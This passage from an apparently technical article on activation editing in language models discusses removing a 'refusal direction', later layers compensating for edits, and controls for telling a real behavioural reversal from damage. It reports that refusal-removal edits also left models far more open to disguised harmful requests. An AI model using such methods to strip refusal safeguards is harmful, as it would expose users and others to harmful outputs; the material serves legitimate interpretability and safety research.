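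One of their five methods is a projection that protects genuine refusal, by first removing any overlap with it from the direction. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Proportion of requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding, answered | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Harmful, handled safely | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Harmful and disguised to get past refusal, handled safely | 0.55 | 0.30 |

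The edit also removed much of the model's resistance to disguised requests, as the third row shows, so it was less precise than the first two rows suggest. All five methods had this effect in all four models, to varying degrees. Goyal and Daumé found that in Qwen2.5 7B's activations, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. An edit that separates harmful from harmless requests along one direction may therefore treat a disguised request as harmless.

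### Later layers that compensate

Removing part of a model can also change what the remaining parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, so that it no longer helped with the fact. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Some of the late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes, called self-repair, together restored about 70 per cent of the score the answer had lost.

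Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they removed single attention heads from several families of models reading ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

MLPs can contribute to this by offsetting what earlier components add. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. If the MLP had subtracted 1.2, the total would have been −0.2, and removing the early component would have raised the score to 0.

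Self-repair can therefore overshoot, although it usually doesn't. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was incomplete on average at every layer past the thirteenth. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varied widely between tokens, and in some cases the correct token's score rose after they removed a head that had been supporting it.

Normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the repair, by their rough estimate. Removing a head's output, like projection, usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges what is left. If a token has a score of 10 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. Enlarging that by 2 per cent gives 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. Enlarging it by 6 per cent gives 10.07, which is higher than the original score even though no later component has responded. But the final normalisation can't by itself change which token scores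 highest, so this kind of overshoot would not turn a refusal into an answer.

Overshooting also works in the wrong direction to explain aversion. Self-repair opposes the edit, so too much of it would make the original behaviour stronger. Suppose that later layers restore a fraction ρ (rho) of whatever an edit takes away. The original contribution is then multiplied by

1 − λ(1 − ρ)

| Fraction restored (ρ) | After projection | After reflection |
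|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

With 70 per cent repair, even a reflection leaves the contribution positive, and λ would have to exceed 3.3 to reverse it. With 120 per cent, an edit meant to remove refusal would increase it. This could also explain why Rocchetti and Ferrara's Qwen model refused more harmful prompts after reflection.

The 70 per cent figure comes from replacing whole attention layers during factual recall, so it may not apply to a single direction. An edit at every layer also deletes whatever later layers write along that direction, so they can restore the behaviour only indirectly.

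However, later layers may react strongly to an edit at a single layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even without an edit. When they deleted one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often changed from opposing that contribution to supplying some of it. They also estimated how a layer responds to small changes along the main directions in the previous layer's output. The most common response was to cancel the change almost exactly, and the next most common was to amplify it by about half. Exact cancellation would make an edit ineffective but wouldn't reverse its effect.

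A researcher can test for compensation by running the edited model twice, once normally and once with the later layers' outputs held at their values from the unedited model. If the opposite behaviour appears only in the normal run, the later layers are producing it.

### Controls for identifying a true reversal

A control edit that uses a random direction should change the activation as much as the real edit does, but projecting out a random direction usually changes it much less. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given activation. If the activation has length 100, projecting out a random direction removes a component of about 1.6, whereas the refusal component might be 10 or 20. A fair comparison subtracts a random vector with the same length as the component that the real edit removes.

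Doing better than random directions is still a fairly weak test, because many other vectors can do nearly as well as the real one. Luo and colleagues adjusted every vector so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In Qwen3 14B, random vectors then had on average 26 per cent of the effect of the real one, while vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real one had 73 per cent.

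Directions for other concepts make a stricter test than random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for a particular task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, three non-random comparison vectors had effects between 0.61 and 0.67, larger than the right vector's 0.54. A comparison with only a random vector, which had an effect of 0.18, would have missed this.

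Adding and subtracting a vector should also have opposite effects. When Raj had four models write free text, a sycophancy vector passed this test. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without it and 2.77 with it added. But adding and subtracting a hallucination vector both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Subtracting the vector was supposed to lower the score, but since both edits raised it, general disruption is a likelier cause of the increase than a reversal.

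A sweep of λ from 0 to 2 gives more information than comparing projection with reflection alone, especially if the researcher repeats it with several reference points. If a biased input has the coefficient a and the neutral coefficient is b, a plain edit reaches neutral at

λ = (a − b)/a

An affine edit measured from b always reaches it at λ = 1. The holiday example shows what this would look like. With the same assumptions as before, an indifferent model picks Lisbon 20 times in 200 trials:

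| Edit (biased and neutral coefficients) | λ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (10 and 0) | 120 | 58 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Plain (5 and −5) | 120 | 88 | 58 | 35 | 20 |
| Plain (20 and 10) | 120 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine, measured from the neutral coefficient (all three) | 120 | 58 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

The strength at which the count reaches 20 depends on the reference point, and the researcher can predict it from the unedited model's activations. If damage to the model caused the change, there would be no reason to expect the count to reach 20 at the predicted strength. The researcher can also use the sweep to tell a two-sided scale from a one-sided switch, because with a switch the count would fall to 20 and stay there however far λ rose.

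At each strength, the researcher also needs to count incoherent replies separately and use more than one judge, because standard safety judges can disagree completely about incoherent text, and measures of refusal can diverge after an edit. The labels also need to cover replies that neither refuse nor comply. When Khindkar and Povarova disabled features linked to harmful requests at a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, formal refusals of those requests fell from 100 to 75 per cent, but 15 per cent of the replies were deflections. A judge limited to "refused" and "complied" would have misclassified them.

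People should check at least a sample of the replies. Luo and colleagues had three people rate the free-text answers from their sycophancy test, and their automatic judge's agreement with those ratings fell short of the standard they had set in advance. The human ratings also changed the conclusion. On answer scores, only Qwen had improved with mistaken users without getting worse with correct ones. In free text, Qwen barely changed, while DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users and did no worse with correct ones.

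If projection had made a model averse to Lisbon, the count would fall below 20 at the predicted strength and keep falling while the replies stayed coherent. If the edit were measured from the neutral coefficient, the count would cross 20 at λ = 1. The same fall would appear with most rewordings of the request, and the other nine cities would keep their shares relative to each other. Random vectors of the same length would leave the count near 120. With the original edit, the count would still fall if the later layers' outputs were held fixed. For refusal, the measure would be the log-odds of refusing, which would have to fall below their level for ordinary harmless requests.
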